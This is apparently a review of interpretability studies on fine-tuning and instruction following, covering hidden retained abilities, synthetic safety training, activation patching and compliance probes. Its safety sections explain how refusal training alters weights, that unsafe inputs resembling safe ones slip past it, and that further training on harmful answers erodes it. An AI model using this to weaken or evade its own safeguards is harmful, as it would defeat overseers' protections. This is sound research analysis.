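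Under one definition, a model has an ability if a linear readout from at least one layer gives the right answer, whatever the model finally outputs. A model can therefore keep an ability it no longer shows. This definition is looser than the one most people would use, since a model could meet it without ever answering correctly.

### Counting b by counting a

In some of the fine-tuning data, the number of b's in each string was always one more than the number of a's. A model could therefore give the correct number of b's by counting the a's and adding one. If f(x) is the number of a's in string x and g(n) = n + 1, the model's answer is g(f(x)). Jain and colleagues call g a wrapper because it is a small addition around an unchanged ability.

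The table gives the percentage accuracy of models that had hardly practised counting b, after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.00001, a hundredth of the peak rate in pretraining. Before fine-tuning, these models counted a correctly every time and b correctly 27.1 per cent of the time.

| Share of fine-tuning strings with exactly one more b than a | Counting b in such strings | Counting b in other strings | Counting a in other strings |
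|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.7 | 99.8 | 10.2 |
| Half | 99.7 | 98.1 | 11.6 |
| 80 per cent | 99.7 | 85.7 | 6.6 |
| All | 100 | 0 | 17.5 |

The models in the last row had learned only the shortcut. Extensive pretraining on counting did not prevent this. When 30 per cent of the counting examples in pretraining were about b, the models counted b with 99.9 per cent accuracy before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning them only on strings that allowed the shortcut cut their accuracy to 19.6 per cent on strings that did not.

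### Looking for the old ability

Judging by their outputs, all the models in the table had nearly forgotten how to count a. To test whether the ability was still there, Jain and colleagues removed neurons from fine-tuned models. They chose the neurons whose removal should most reduce the loss on counting a, using the estimate that setting a weight w to zero changes the loss L by roughly −w × ∂L/∂w. In models that had learned the shortcut at a low learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count a, and accuracy on b fell. Removing a few neurons can hardly create a counting procedure, so it must have remained in the rest of the network.

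Linear probes could still recover the number of a's from the hidden states in most settings. This is expected in a model that counts b's by counting a's and adding one, because it needs the number of a's for its answer. In a harder test, models were trained to give the number of b's when the instruction asked for a's, and a probe could still recover the correct number.

Sometimes a different instruction was enough to recover the ability. In one experiment, pretraining included three tokens that all meant "count". The researchers then fine-tuned the model to count b using one of these tokens. Afterwards, the model could no longer count a with that token, but it still counted a perfectly with either of the other two, provided that b had been common in pretraining. Fine-tuning had left the ability intact but changed which instructions triggered it.

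### How quickly the ability returns

Jain and colleagues also trained the fine-tuned models to count *a* again, with an even lower learning rate. Models whose pretraining had often included counting *b* recovered within 100 to 1,000 steps, while those whose pretraining had rarely included it took about 3,000. A model that had first learned to count *b* needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate to learn to count *a*. Models trained to give wrong answers about *a* recovered about as quickly as the others. The researchers saw similar recovery in a small model that writes stories.

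A model that relearns in a few hundred steps has clearly kept something useful. The difference between 3,000 and 4,500 steps is weaker evidence. Even fast relearning doesn't show that the whole procedure survived, because the extra training might have repaired it. The pruning results are better evidence of whether it survived, since removing neurons adds nothing to the network.

### When the learning rate is too high

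Fine-tuning sometimes removes the old ability. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned two compiled models at four learning rates, using data that contained no shortcut. One model had to switch from counting a's to counting b's. The other could sort letters and report the fifth, and had to learn to report the letter at a different position. The table gives percentage accuracy on the new task.

| Learning rate | Counting b | Reporting a different position |
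|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 28.7 | 91.1 |
| 0.001 | 27.2 | 28.5 |
| 0.01 | 98.8 | 52.6 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 99.3 |

The sorting model did well at the lowest learning rate because it kept its sorting step and changed only the position it read from. At higher rates, fine-tuning damaged the sorting, and accuracy recovered only at 0.1, presumably because the model had learned another method. The counting model needed a rate of 0.01 to learn to attend to b. It still attended to a, and further training at a very low rate restored the old ability. The researchers could not restore it after fine-tuning at 0.1.

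The claim that fine-tuning leaves old abilities in place therefore holds for low learning rates, which are common in practice, but not for fine-tuning in general. The exact rates mean little for ordinary models, because compiled models have unusually sparse weights and the researchers had to add random noise to those weights before they could train the models stably.

### Refusing some combinations of task and text

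Safety training aims to make a model refuse some requests and carry out others that need the same skills, rather than replace one task with another as the counting experiments do. Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, built a synthetic version of this training by dividing each input into operators (what to do) and operands (what to do it to). In "design a bicycle", "design" is the operator and "bicycle" is the operand.

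Their operands are strings of 15 to 25 symbols from a grammar. Each operator replaces every symbol with another, one to one, and each input has two operators to apply in turn. If the first turns p into q and the second turns q into r, p becomes r.

Whether an input is safe can depend on the combination of its operator and its text. For example, designing a bicycle and giving the history of bombs are both harmless, but designing a bomb is not. The grammar therefore produces two kinds of text, A and B. Of the ten operators in the safety training, two are safe with both kinds, two are unsafe with both, and six are safe with A but unsafe with B. For those six, the model has to consider the operator and the text together. When an input is unsafe, the correct output is a "null" symbol in every position, which represents a refusal.

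Jain and colleagues used a model of the same size as in the counting experiments and compared three training methods. The preferred output is y⁺ and the other is y⁻. For an unsafe input, y⁺ is the null output and y⁻ is the result of applying the operators. For a safe input, the two are swapped. The loss ℓ(y) is low when the model gives y a high probability, and ℓ₀(y) is the same loss before safety training.

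| Method | Training objective | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Minimise ℓ(y⁺) | Makes the preferred output more likely |
| Unlearning | Minimise ℓ(y⁺) − γℓ(y⁻) | Also makes the other output less likely |
| Direct preference optimisation (DPO) | Maximise log σ(β[ℓ₀(y⁺) − ℓ(y⁺)] − γ[ℓ₀(y⁻) − ℓ(y⁻)]) | Does both, measured against the model before safety training |

Here β and γ are constants that set the strength of each term, and σ is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. On ordinary test inputs, all three methods reached at least 98.6 per cent accuracy on safe ones and 99.6 per cent on unsafe ones, so any important differences between the methods had to be inside the model.

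### How far apart safe and unsafe inputs are

To measure the separation at each layer, Jain and colleagues averaged the model's internal vectors for safe inputs and for unsafe ones, giving μ_safe and μ_unsafe. For an input with vector h, they calculated

τ = ‖h − μ_unsafe‖ − ‖h − μ_safe‖

where the double bars mean distance. An input that lies 5 units from the unsafe average and 2 from the safe one has τ = 3. Safe inputs should score above zero and unsafe ones below it. After safety training they did, and the gap was widest in the deeper layers.

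A model must separate the groups somewhat by the last layer to answer correctly, as with Wu and Varshney's clusters. The comparison between methods is more informative, because their accuracy was nearly the same. Unlearning and DPO separated the groups more than supervised fine-tuning did, and a higher learning rate also increased the separation.

After DPO, a single direction accounted for nearly 62 per cent of the variance among unsafe inputs in the last layer, compared with 12 per cent among safe ones. The output for unsafe inputs also became less sensitive to small changes in the input. Both effects are to be expected when every unsafe input has the same answer.

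### Null space

To find the source of this separation, Jain and colleagues subtracted the weights before safety training from those after it:

ΔW = W_after − W_before

They focused on the multilayer perceptrons in the last two layers and found that ΔW, the change in the weights, mostly adds outputs in directions that the old weights could not produce. For example, suppose the old weights W turn an input (x₁, x₂) into (x₁ + x₂, 0), and ΔW turns it into (0, x₁ − x₂). W always gives 0 in the second coordinate, which is where ΔW adds its output.

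| Input | Output of W | Output of ΔW | Output after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe: (2, 2) | (4, 0) | (0, 0) | (4, 0) |
| Unsafe: (3, 1) | (4, 0) | (0, 2) | (4, 2) |

The old weights give both inputs the same output. After training, the outputs differ in their second number, which later layers can use as a signal to refuse. The safe input's output does not change.

The null space of a matrix is the set of vectors that it turns into zero. For W, this includes (1, −1), because 1 − 1 = 0. The study uses the null space of the transpose Wᵀ, which is W with its rows and columns swapped. This null space contains the output directions that W can never produce, such as (0, 1) in the example. When the researchers write that safety training sends unsafe inputs into the null space, they mean that the layer keeps its old output, 4 in the example, and adds a component in one of these directions, not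 that it erases the inputs.

Some of this alignment would arise by chance. The layer turns 192 numbers into 768, so the old weights can produce outputs in at most 192 independent directions, leaving at least 576 unused. A random direction would on average have about √(576/768) ≈ 87 per cent of its length in the unused part, so a high figure is weak evidence by itself. Better evidence is that safety training scored higher than the control, which was ordinary instruction fine-tuning.

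They also found that ΔW responded strongly to unsafe inputs and hardly at all to safe ones. To test its effect, they replaced the old weights with W + αΔW. Raising α from 0 to 1 increased the separation between safe and unsafe inputs, and raising it further made supervised fine-tuning more robust while preserving performance on safe inputs. This intervention is stronger evidence than the geometry because it shows that the size of the weight change controls the behaviour. However, if the model represents an unsafe input much like a safe one, ΔW barely responds and the model treats the input as safe.

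### What the synthetic tasks favour

Both studies used tasks on which a model does better if it keeps its old abilities. The shortcut for counting b depends on counting a. In the safety data, the model still needs six of the operators for text of kind A, so deleting them would cause mistakes on safe inputs. A switch that detects the unsafe combinations is a simpler solution. Only the two operators that are unsafe with both kinds of text could be deleted without causing such mistakes, so they would be the best place to look for real deletion.

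Using a single refusal symbol also simplifies the problem. Real refusals vary in wording, and real models may answer part of a request or offer a safer alternative, so there is less reason to expect unsafe inputs to collapse towards one direction. One-to-one operators leave out partial knowledge, because the model either knows a replacement or does not. A model with 3 million parameters and a few operators also has far fewer abilities than a large model, so fewer could overlap or interfere with each other.

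### Habits and skills in larger models

*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a dominant view that fine-tuning mainly draws out abilities from pretraining. Findings that about 1,000 examples can be enough to align a model support this view, but more recent experiments suggest that it fits some kinds of fine-tuning much better than others.

Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, fine-tuned three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on 12 narrow tasks. As a transformer processes a prompt, it stores vectors called keys and values for each token, and later tokens attend to these. Loos and Eberle took the vectors stored by a fine-tuned model and had the original model generate the answer from them. The original model then usually showed the trained habit, such as replying in German or refusing harmless requests. In the reverse test, a fine-tuned model mostly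 lost such habits when it generated its answer from the original model's vectors. Most of the effect came from a few token positions, especially those of tokens that were the same in every training example, such as the ones marking the end of the user's message.

Unlike habits, new skills such as extracting records in a fixed format or turning sentences into a tree of intentions generally did not transfer with the stored vectors. For these skills, the model needed its new weights while writing the answer. The results for habits fit the idea that fine-tuning makes a small change that triggers what a model can already do, while those for skills suggest a more substantial change. The fine-tuned models relied less on the stored vectors for their habits at higher learning rates, or when Loos and Eberle trained all the weights instead of a small set of added ones.

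Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, argue that earlier studies found small changes because they used tasks the model could already do. They fine-tuned models on arithmetic and other mathematical tasks that the models were initially poor at, and tracked the circuit for each task during training. The connections in the circuit changed two to three times as fast as its components. This suggests that fine-tuning rewired existing components and did more than add a thin layer on top. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, though, because a component stays in the circuit as long as any one of its connections does.

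Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, dispute the idea that safety training makes a separate change to a model's weights. In five open models, they found the directions in which safety or alignment training had altered the weights most. They then trained the models further, on either mathematics or harmful answers, and kept only the part of the new change that lay along those directions. This improved mathematics more than keeping an equally large part along random directions, but it also made the models more harmful. Any change along these directions seems to have a large effect. When the training data mixed mathematics with harmful answers, removing the part of the change along these directions reduced both harmfulness and mathematical ability.

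This does not directly contradict the 2024 experiments, in which Jain and colleagues asked which inputs activate the safety change. Ponkshe and colleagues asked whether its directions serve only safety, and a change can respond mainly to unsafe inputs and still use directions that matter for other things. But Ponkshe and colleagues also found that harmful and helpful prompts activated overlapping regions inside the models, so the clean separation in the synthetic model may be due in large part to its simple data.

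### Building new combinations

Fine-tuning may also build new abilities by combining old ones. Several recent studies test this with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct final answers. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model had to solve a chain of three to five small algebra problems, using each result in the next problem. Reinforcement learning helped considerably if earlier supervised training had included chains of two, but not at all if that training had included no chains, even though the model could solve the individual problems.

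*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning can produce new skills if the model already has the component skills. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) describes similar gains on string transformations, where the model has to nest known functions, as in f₇(f₁₁(x), f₃(x)). Findings differ on whether having the component skills is enough. *Select and Improve* concludes that some practice at combining them was essential in its own setting, and acknowledges a conflict with an earlier study in which reinforcement learning taught a model to combine skills it already had.

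What a model learns just before reinforcement learning can also affect its later performance. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) used synthetic reasoning problems to separate the effects of the training stages. With the same total computation, adding an intermediate stage before reinforcement learning improved results on the hardest unfamiliar problems by 10.8 per cent over reinforcement learning alone.

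## Where pretrained models process an instruction

Researchers studying an existing model can choose its prompt but not what it learned in pretraining. A minimal pair is two prompts that differ only in the instruction and have different correct answers. Activation patching between the two can show which layers and token positions carry the instruction's effect on the answer.

Pola and Balasubramanian use minimal pairs to find the depth at which a model stops reading an instruction and starts carrying it out. They tested three instruction-tuned Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters.

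### One keyword, two answers

Each prompt contains some content, an instruction and a line about format, such as "Final answer only: one word". The two prompts in a pair differ only in one keyword in the instruction.

| Dataset | Content | Keyword and answer |
|---|---|---|
| Key-value | A record with "glyph: sigma" and "fruit: orange" | "glyph": sigma; "fruit": orange |
| Quote attribution | Jack suggests going to the park, Ben to the river | "park": jack; "river": ben |
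| Letter selection | The word "moonlight" | "first": m; "last": t |

The two keywords always have the same number of tokens, so the hidden states in the two runs line up. The keyword changes the operation only in letter selection. In the key-value and quote datasets, it changes what the model has to look up.

The two-hop versions chain two of these tasks. For example, the model has to take the value of a chosen field and return its first letter. If the record contains "color: indigo" and "animal: camel", the answer is "i" for "color" and "c" for "animal".

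### Patching the keyword layer by layer

Pola and Balasubramanian patch the keyword's state from one prompt, S, into the other, B, at one layer at a time. Their measure for layer ℓ is

FlipRate(ℓ) = (1/N) Σ 1[answer to Bₙ after the patch = correct answer to Sₙ]

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. If 45 of 50 prompts switch to the other answer, the flip rate is 0.9.

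Suppose the keyword is "glyph" in B and "fruit" in S, and later tokens read it mainly in layers 5 to 8 of a 16-layer model. A patch at layer 4 changes the keyword's state before those tokens read it, so they read "fruit" and the model answers "orange". By layer 12, they have already read "glyph". A patch there still changes the state at the keyword, but later layers make little use of that position, so the model answers "sigma".

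To locate the drop, the researchers fit a step to the curve of flip rates. They choose the layer k that minimises

Σ (rate − average up to k)² + Σ (rate − average after k)²

where the first sum covers layers up to k and the second covers the rest. They call this layer the instruction onset. The method finds a step in any curve, including a gradual one. Rates of 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0 would give a change point exactly in the middle, so the fitted layer alone is no evidence of a sudden change.

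In all three datasets and all three models, the flip rate was high in the early layers and close to zero in the later ones. The researchers describe the onset as consistent across the Llama models, but note that its depth varied with the task and the model. In the two-hop versions, the onset came at about the same depth as in the simpler tasks.

### What had to happen anyway

The transformer's design fixes both ends of this curve. Patching the keyword before the first layer is the same as rewriting the prompt, so the answer must change whenever the model can answer S correctly. Patching it after the last layer can't have any effect, because no layers remain to carry information from the keyword to other positions. The flip rate must therefore fall, and only where and how steeply it falls is informative.

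The control test was also bound to succeed. Pola and Balasubramanian patched tokens from the content and found a flip rate of zero at every layer. But the content comes before the keyword, and tokens can't attend to later ones, so the content's hidden states are identical in B and S, and patching them changes nothing. A more useful control would patch tokens after the keyword, such as those in the format line, because their states can differ.

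In the 8-billion-parameter model, patching the final token of the prompt had almost no effect before the onset but began to change answers shortly afterwards. The effect never became as strong as that of the early keyword patches. This is puzzling because the model predicts its answer from the final token's last state, so replacing that state should switch the answer as reliably as rewriting the keyword. The researchers interpret the gap as a weaker influence at this position but don't explain how it could arise.

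### Does execution begin at the onset?

Pola and Balasubramanian conclude that execution begins at the onset, but the keyword results show only that later layers no longer need the keyword's own position. The information has moved to later tokens, and either of two processes would produce the same curve. The model may have copied the request for "glyph" to those tokens without yet looking anything up. Or it may have found "sigma" while still processing the keyword, since the record comes earlier in the prompt, and then passed on the answer.

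The two-hop results also fit this narrower interpretation. The choice between "color" and "animal" matters only for the lookup. Taking the first letter of the result does not require the keyword, so adding that step should not make the model read the keyword for longer.

Prompts with different records as well as different requests can separate the two forms. Suppose S contains "glyph: delta" and "fruit: mango", with the request "fruit", while B still contains sigma and orange, with the request "glyph".

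| Answer to B after the patch | What the patch supplied |
|---|---|
| sigma | Nothing that changed the answer |
| orange | The request for "fruit", which the model carried out on B's record |
| mango | An answer already retrieved from S's record |

Variengien and Winsor (2023), in *Look Before You Leap*, ran this type of test at the last token of the prompt. In one task, Pythia-2.8b, an open model, answered questions about short stories. Patching before layer 13 had no effect. When the patch was applied at layer 15 or 16, the model answered the source prompt's question about the target prompt's story, with its usual accuracy. From about layer 27 onward, the patch mainly carried over the source prompt's own answer instead. The request therefore reached the last token well before the model had finished retrieving the answer.

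The same effect, in which the model applied one prompt's request to the other's content, appeared in 98 of the 106 model-task pairs tested. The 18 models included the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. The patch also worked between prompts with the question before the story and prompts with it after, so the patched state represented more than the question's wording or position.

Variengien and Winsor suspect that the model does much of its interpretation of the question earlier, at the question's own tokens. The sudden change at layer 15 would then be when the finished request reaches the last token. If the Llama 3 models work similarly, the onset is when the request leaves the keyword, and most of the retrieval happens afterwards. Testing this would require patching the keyword itself between prompts with different records.

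A similar shift occurs without any instruction. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) describes patching experiments on OLMo-2-13B and two other models, which had to finish a passive sentence after reading its active version, such as "the linguist will see the student". The effective position for a patch was the subject, "linguist", in early layers and the final token in late layers. A shift of influence to the final token is therefore not specific to following instructions.

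*Where Does In-Context Learning Happen in Large Language Models?* studies the question by blocking attention to the instructions and examples in a prompt, layer by layer. In translation and code generation, models including Llama 3.1 8B no longer needed to attend to this context after a certain layer. This is more direct evidence that later layers can do without the original tokens, but it doesn't show how much of the task the model has already carried out by then.

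### Instruction vectors

If information about the request moves on from the keyword, it may collect at the end of the instruction, before the model reads the input. In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva and colleagues looked for a summary of the request there in OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. OLMo-2 is useful for this because its developers released the base model, a version after supervised fine-tuning, and a version further trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO).

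The researchers wrote two pairs of contrasting tasks. For an adjective, the model gives either the comparative or the antonym, so the correct answer for "fast" is "faster" or "slow", depending on the task. For an animal, it gives either a typical colour or whether the animal can fly. They also used four tasks from BigBench, a public collection of tests, including counting objects and identifying sarcasm.

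They ran the full prompt and saved the state at the last token of the instruction, usually a full stop. Next they replaced the instruction with a single filler token, followed by the same input, and patched the saved state into the filler's position. The saved state cannot contain the answer, because the model computed it before reaching the input. The researchers call these states instruction vectors. (Function vectors, by contrast, combine attention-head outputs from the end of the whole prompt.)

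The main measure is the reciprocal rank of the correct answer among all possible next tokens. If a patch moves "slow" from 20th place to 5th, its reciprocal rank rises from 0.05 to 0.20, a gain of 0.15. The table gives the largest average gain from patching one or two layers in the 1-billion-parameter models.

| Task | Base | Supervised | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
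| Antonym | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Colour | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Can it fly? | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

These states clearly contain usable information about the instruction, but gains this small don't support Bigoulaeva and colleagues' claim that the last token stores sufficient information. Restoring the right answer to first place from far down the list would raise its reciprocal rank by nearly 1. In the supervised 1-billion-parameter model, no combination of one or two layers raised the average reciprocal rank on any of the four BigBench tasks.

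The base model gained at least as much as the tuned ones, so instruction tuning did not create these vectors. Their location changed somewhat, however. For the flying task, the best pair of layers was 4 and 8 in the base model and 3 and 7 in both tuned versions.

### When two layers do more than their sum

The researchers report that these vectors are superadditive, meaning that patching two layers together does at least as much as the two separate patches combined:

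f(i and j) ≥ f(i) + f(j)

Here f is the gain from a patch, and i and j are layers. For example, on the flying task in the base model, patching layers 4 and 8 together gained 0.17, while patching either alone gained no more than about 0.05.

The inequality does not always hold. On the antonym task, layers 0 and 3 of the DPO model gave gains of 0.10 and 0.11 separately but only 0.07 together, so their effects interact there too, in the opposite direction.

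Bigoulaeva and colleagues nevertheless report that the inequality holds significantly for every model and task. For each of the ten best layer combinations, they scored each sample 1 if the inequality held and 0 if it did not, and ran a t-test on the scores. The resulting p-values are as small as 10⁻²⁰⁰ and beyond, but they appear to come from an error. For layers 3 and 7 of the supervised model on the flying task, the reported t-value is −1,012. That is what the formula gives if the inequality held in 62 of 100 samples and the researchers compared the share, 0.62, with 50 instead of 0.5:

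t = (0.62 − 50) / √(0.62 × 0.38 / 99) ≈ −1,012

Any share between 0 and 1 is far from 50, so almost any result would look significant. Working backwards from other t-values in the same way shows that the inequality held in 88 per cent of samples for one pair of layers on the antonym task, but in only 8 per cent for a pair on a BigBench task.

The scoring also counts ties. On the antonym task, layers 3 and 15 of the supervised model together gained 0.14, the same as layer 3 alone. A better test would check whether the average of f(i and j) − f(i) − f(j) differs from zero, and would include layers chosen without looking at their combined effect.

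Such interactions can arise if the input's tokens need information from the instruction at two stages, since supplying it at only one may then do very little. Both patches apply to the same token position, so the patch at layer 8 overwrites the effect of the patch at layer 4 there. The earlier patch can matter only through what the input's tokens read from that position between those layers.

The filler token may make the interactions larger. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that interaction tends to shrink when the patched states are similar, and a filler token's state is probably very different from that of a full stop after an instruction. Patching between the comparative and antonym instructions would change the state less and use the contrasting tasks more naturally.

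### Why single scores can mislead

Many methods for finding circuits patch one component at a time and keep those with the largest effects. If two components have an effect only in combination, each may score zero, and the method will discard both.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured such effects in GPT-2 small, on a task where the model completes a sentence with the right one of two names. Other researchers had already identified a circuit of 26 attention heads for this task. Knocking out those 26 heads lowered the model's preference for the right name by 4.75 units, but knocking out all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit helped when the circuit was intact and pushed towards the wrong name when it was gone:

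4.75 (circuit) + 1.44 (other heads) − 2.52 (interaction) ≈ 3.68

Scoring heads one at a time can also miss backup heads. Knocking out one backup head reduced the preference by 0.05 in the intact model, but by 0.31 after the researchers had knocked out the main heads that copy the name.

Testing every combination of components quickly becomes impractical. A model with 16 layers has 120 pairs of layers and 560 sets of three, and GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) proposes scoring each component by its average effect across sets of interacting components, while holding certain later states fixed so that backup components outside the set can't compensate.

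Bigoulaeva and colleagues go further and argue that ordinary circuit diagrams cannot represent such interactions. That seems too strong, because a component in a diagram can have two inputs and need both. The difficulty is finding both inputs when testing them one at a time.

### Do instruction vectors select circuits?

To avoid patching altogether, Bigoulaeva and colleagues traced how information flows from each token to the answer in the 1-billion-parameter models. Their method starts by treating the model as linear for one particular input. For example, a ReLU neuron outputs zero for a negative input and passes a positive one through unchanged. Once the input is known, each neuron simply multiplies by 0 or 1. With the attention weights and normalisation fixed in the same way, the model becomes a sum of paths. Each path leads from one token through a series of layers and attention heads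 to the output, and contributes

W_U P W_E T

where T stands for the token, W_E turns it into a vector, P combines the linear steps along the path, and W_U converts the result into a score for every possible next token.

There were far too many paths to examine, so the researchers followed each head only to the token it attended to most. They kept the paths that placed the correct answer among the top 100 tokens, then recorded which heads appeared on the kept paths that started from the end of the instruction. The table compares the heads for the comparative and antonym tasks. A score of 1 means both tasks used the same heads, and 0.5 means half of the heads used by either task were used by both.

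| Model | Layers 0–2 | Layers 6–9 | Layers 10–15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Supervised | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| DPO | 0.91 | 0.29 | 0.50 |

The tuned models used nearly the same heads for both tasks in the early layers and more distinct heads in the later layers. Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that early layers build the instruction vector by a shared process, and that the vector then selects a circuit for the task. They also conclude that the base model forms such vectors, but that these vectors can select circuits only after instruction tuning.

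The evidence that tuning plays a role is weak. The base model's heads also differed between tasks in the middle layers, and its overlap in the last six layers was about the same as the supervised model's. When the researchers followed each head's two most attended tokens instead of one, the base model separated the tasks most, with an overlap of 0.58 in those layers, compared with 0.75 for the supervised model and 0.83 for the DPO model.

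Finding that the two tasks use different heads doesn't show that the instruction vector selected them, either. The tasks have different answers, and that alone could change which paths favour the correct answer. Variengien and Winsor found heads in Pythia-2.8b that helped retrieve the city in a story only when it was a particular city, such as Cusco, even though the question was the same. To test for selection, a researcher could patch the antonym vector into a comparative prompt and check whether the later heads in use change along with the answer.

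*Represented but misread* (2026) gives better evidence of where tuning changes a model, because it swaps hidden states between a base model and its fine-tuned version. On prompts containing textbook summaries, the instruction's positions accounted for part of the difference between the two versions in the lower layers of both OLMo 2 and Apertus, another open model. From layer 14 onward, the difference came from the positions after the text. This fits the idea that tuning affects how a model uses an instruction later on, but it doesn't identify instruction vectors as the cause.

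### One-word answers

Pola and Balasubramanian judge the model by a one-word answer, and Bigoulaeva and colleagues by the rank of a single token. An instruction such as "reply in French" has to affect every word of a reply, and neither study shows whether the model uses the instruction again as it writes. The reply's tokens may matter a great deal, given the results of Waldis, Choshen and colleagues in *Instructions Shape Production of Language, not Processing*. They found that task information in the prompt's tokens stayed stable across prompts and was only weakly related to performance, while task information in the output tokens varied much more and correlated strongly with performance.

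Having to recall facts could also change where an instruction takes effect. In the two contrasting pairs, only the animal tasks require facts about the world, and those facts are all common knowledge. Both studies keep the instruction separate from the input, whereas people often mix the two or add a condition at the end.

The flying task, one of the longer instructions, starts with a request to determine whether the animal can fly and ends with a direction to print "yes" or "no". More of the high-ranking paths started from the full stop after the first sentence than from the one at the end. The model may have summarised the request as soon as it was complete, so a researcher who patched only the last token could miss much of this processing.

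Each study also covers a single model family, using models with at most 8 billion parameters. The prompts vary which task the model should do, so the studies cannot settle the dispute over whether models also have a general signal for complying with instructions.

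## Whether one mechanism serves all instructions

A model can represent an instruction clearly and still fail to follow it. Wu and Varshney's clusters show which task a model associates with a prompt, as do the instruction vectors that form before the model reads the input, but neither shows whether the answer will comply. Some researchers have therefore looked for a separate signal of compliance and asked whether it is the same for every kind of instruction.

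Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs “know” internally when they follow instructions?*, report a direction in the hidden states that predicts compliance before the model writes anything. Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026), in *How LLMs Follow Instructions*, argue that no universal mechanism exists and that signs of compliance appear only once the response has begun. They cite the earlier study as evidence for a general "instruction-following dimension", but that study's direction also failed on new kinds of instruction, so the two papers disagree mainly about when a signal appears.

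### A direction that predicts compliance

Heo and colleagues started from IFEval, a benchmark that Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. Each of its about 500 prompts combines a request, such as writing a CV, with one or more constraints that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. There are 25 types of constraint, and different constraints come with different requests, so a probe trained on IFEval might detect the topic of the request instead of whether the model follows the constraints.

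To prevent this, Heo and colleagues built IFEval-simple, which pairs the same 100 requests with each of five types of constraint. Depending on the type, the response must include certain keywords, avoid certain keywords, repeat a keyword a set number of times, contain placeholders, or end with a given sentence. Four models with up to 13 billion parameters answered the prompts, always choosing the most likely next token, and a program checked the answers. The researchers then trained linear probes to predict compliance from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt.

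Heo and colleagues scored the probes by AUROC, which is the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The last column is calculated from the success rates they report for each constraint.

| Model | Probe on new requests | Probe on a new type of constraint | Knowing only the type of constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
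| Llama-2-7B | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.85 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.91 |

The probes worked on new requests but performed near chance on a type of constraint they had not been trained on. Results were similar with all 25 types and 20 requests for each. Heo and colleagues conclude that there may be no "global" direction for following instructions.

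### What the type of constraint already predicts

The last column suggests a simpler explanation for the probes' success. Suppose a model satisfies one constraint on 90 of 100 requests and another on 30 of 100. A probe that recognises the constraint, and nothing else, will rank every prompt with the first above every prompt with the second. There are 120 successes and 80 failures, which makes 9,600 pairs. The success ranks higher in 6,300 of these and ties in 3,000, so the AUROC is

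(6,300 + 3,000/2) / 9,600 ≈ 0.81

The success rates in IFEval-simple varied widely. Phi-3-mini, for example, always satisfied the constraint on repeating a keyword. In all four models, a predictor that knew only the type of constraint would have done slightly better than the probe. This comparison assumes that Heo and colleagues trained each probe on all five types together. Their design suggests this, but they do not state it.

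The same explanation would account for the failure on new types, because recognising the type of constraint doesn't help rank test prompts that all share it. The probes also did no better at the last token of the finished response, where they scored between 0.72 and 0.86. A probe that tracked compliance itself should have improved with the whole response available.

*Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (Agarwal, 2026) shows how much the choice of baseline can matter. Probes on a Llama model's hidden states had to predict, before the model wrote a recipe, which of five ingredients it would leave out. The best probe was right 83.8 per cent of the time, compared with 65.0 per cent for always guessing the more common outcome overall. But the model left out heavy cream 94 per cent of the time and garlic only 19 per cent, so guessing the more common outcome for each ingredient was right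 77.4 per cent of the time. The hidden states added only 6.4 points to that. Even this gain may have come from recognising which dishes normally contain soy sauce or sugar, the two ingredients responsible for most of it.

### Moving along a direction

Heo and colleagues also shifted the models' hidden states along the direction their probes had found. This raised compliance from 57 to 59 per cent in Llama-2-7B and from 61 to 65 per cent in Llama-2-13B, while shifts in random directions lowered it to 55 and 54 per cent. Response quality stayed about the same. The direction therefore has some influence on behaviour, though the gains are small. They found that the direction was more closely related to how a prompt was phrased than to how difficult the constraint was or how familiar the request was.

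Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, used a separate vector for each constraint. They compared hidden states at the last prompt token for requests with and without the constraint, such as "List some facts about Lionel Messi" with and without a demand for JSON, a structured data format. The average difference, rescaled to length 1, gives a direction u. During a new response, they change the hidden state h at one layer to

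h + (z̄ − h·u)u

where h·u measures how far the state lies along u, and z̄ is the average of this measure for prompts that contain the constraint. If z̄ is 6 and the new state measures 2, they add 4 units.

When the prompt did not mention the constraint, adding the vector raised compliance with format constraints from about 10 to 30 per cent. Compliance was above zero without the vector because a model may, for instance, happen to write a sentence without commas. When the prompt did mention the constraint, compliance started between 60 and 90 per cent, and adding the vector clearly raised it in two of the four models.

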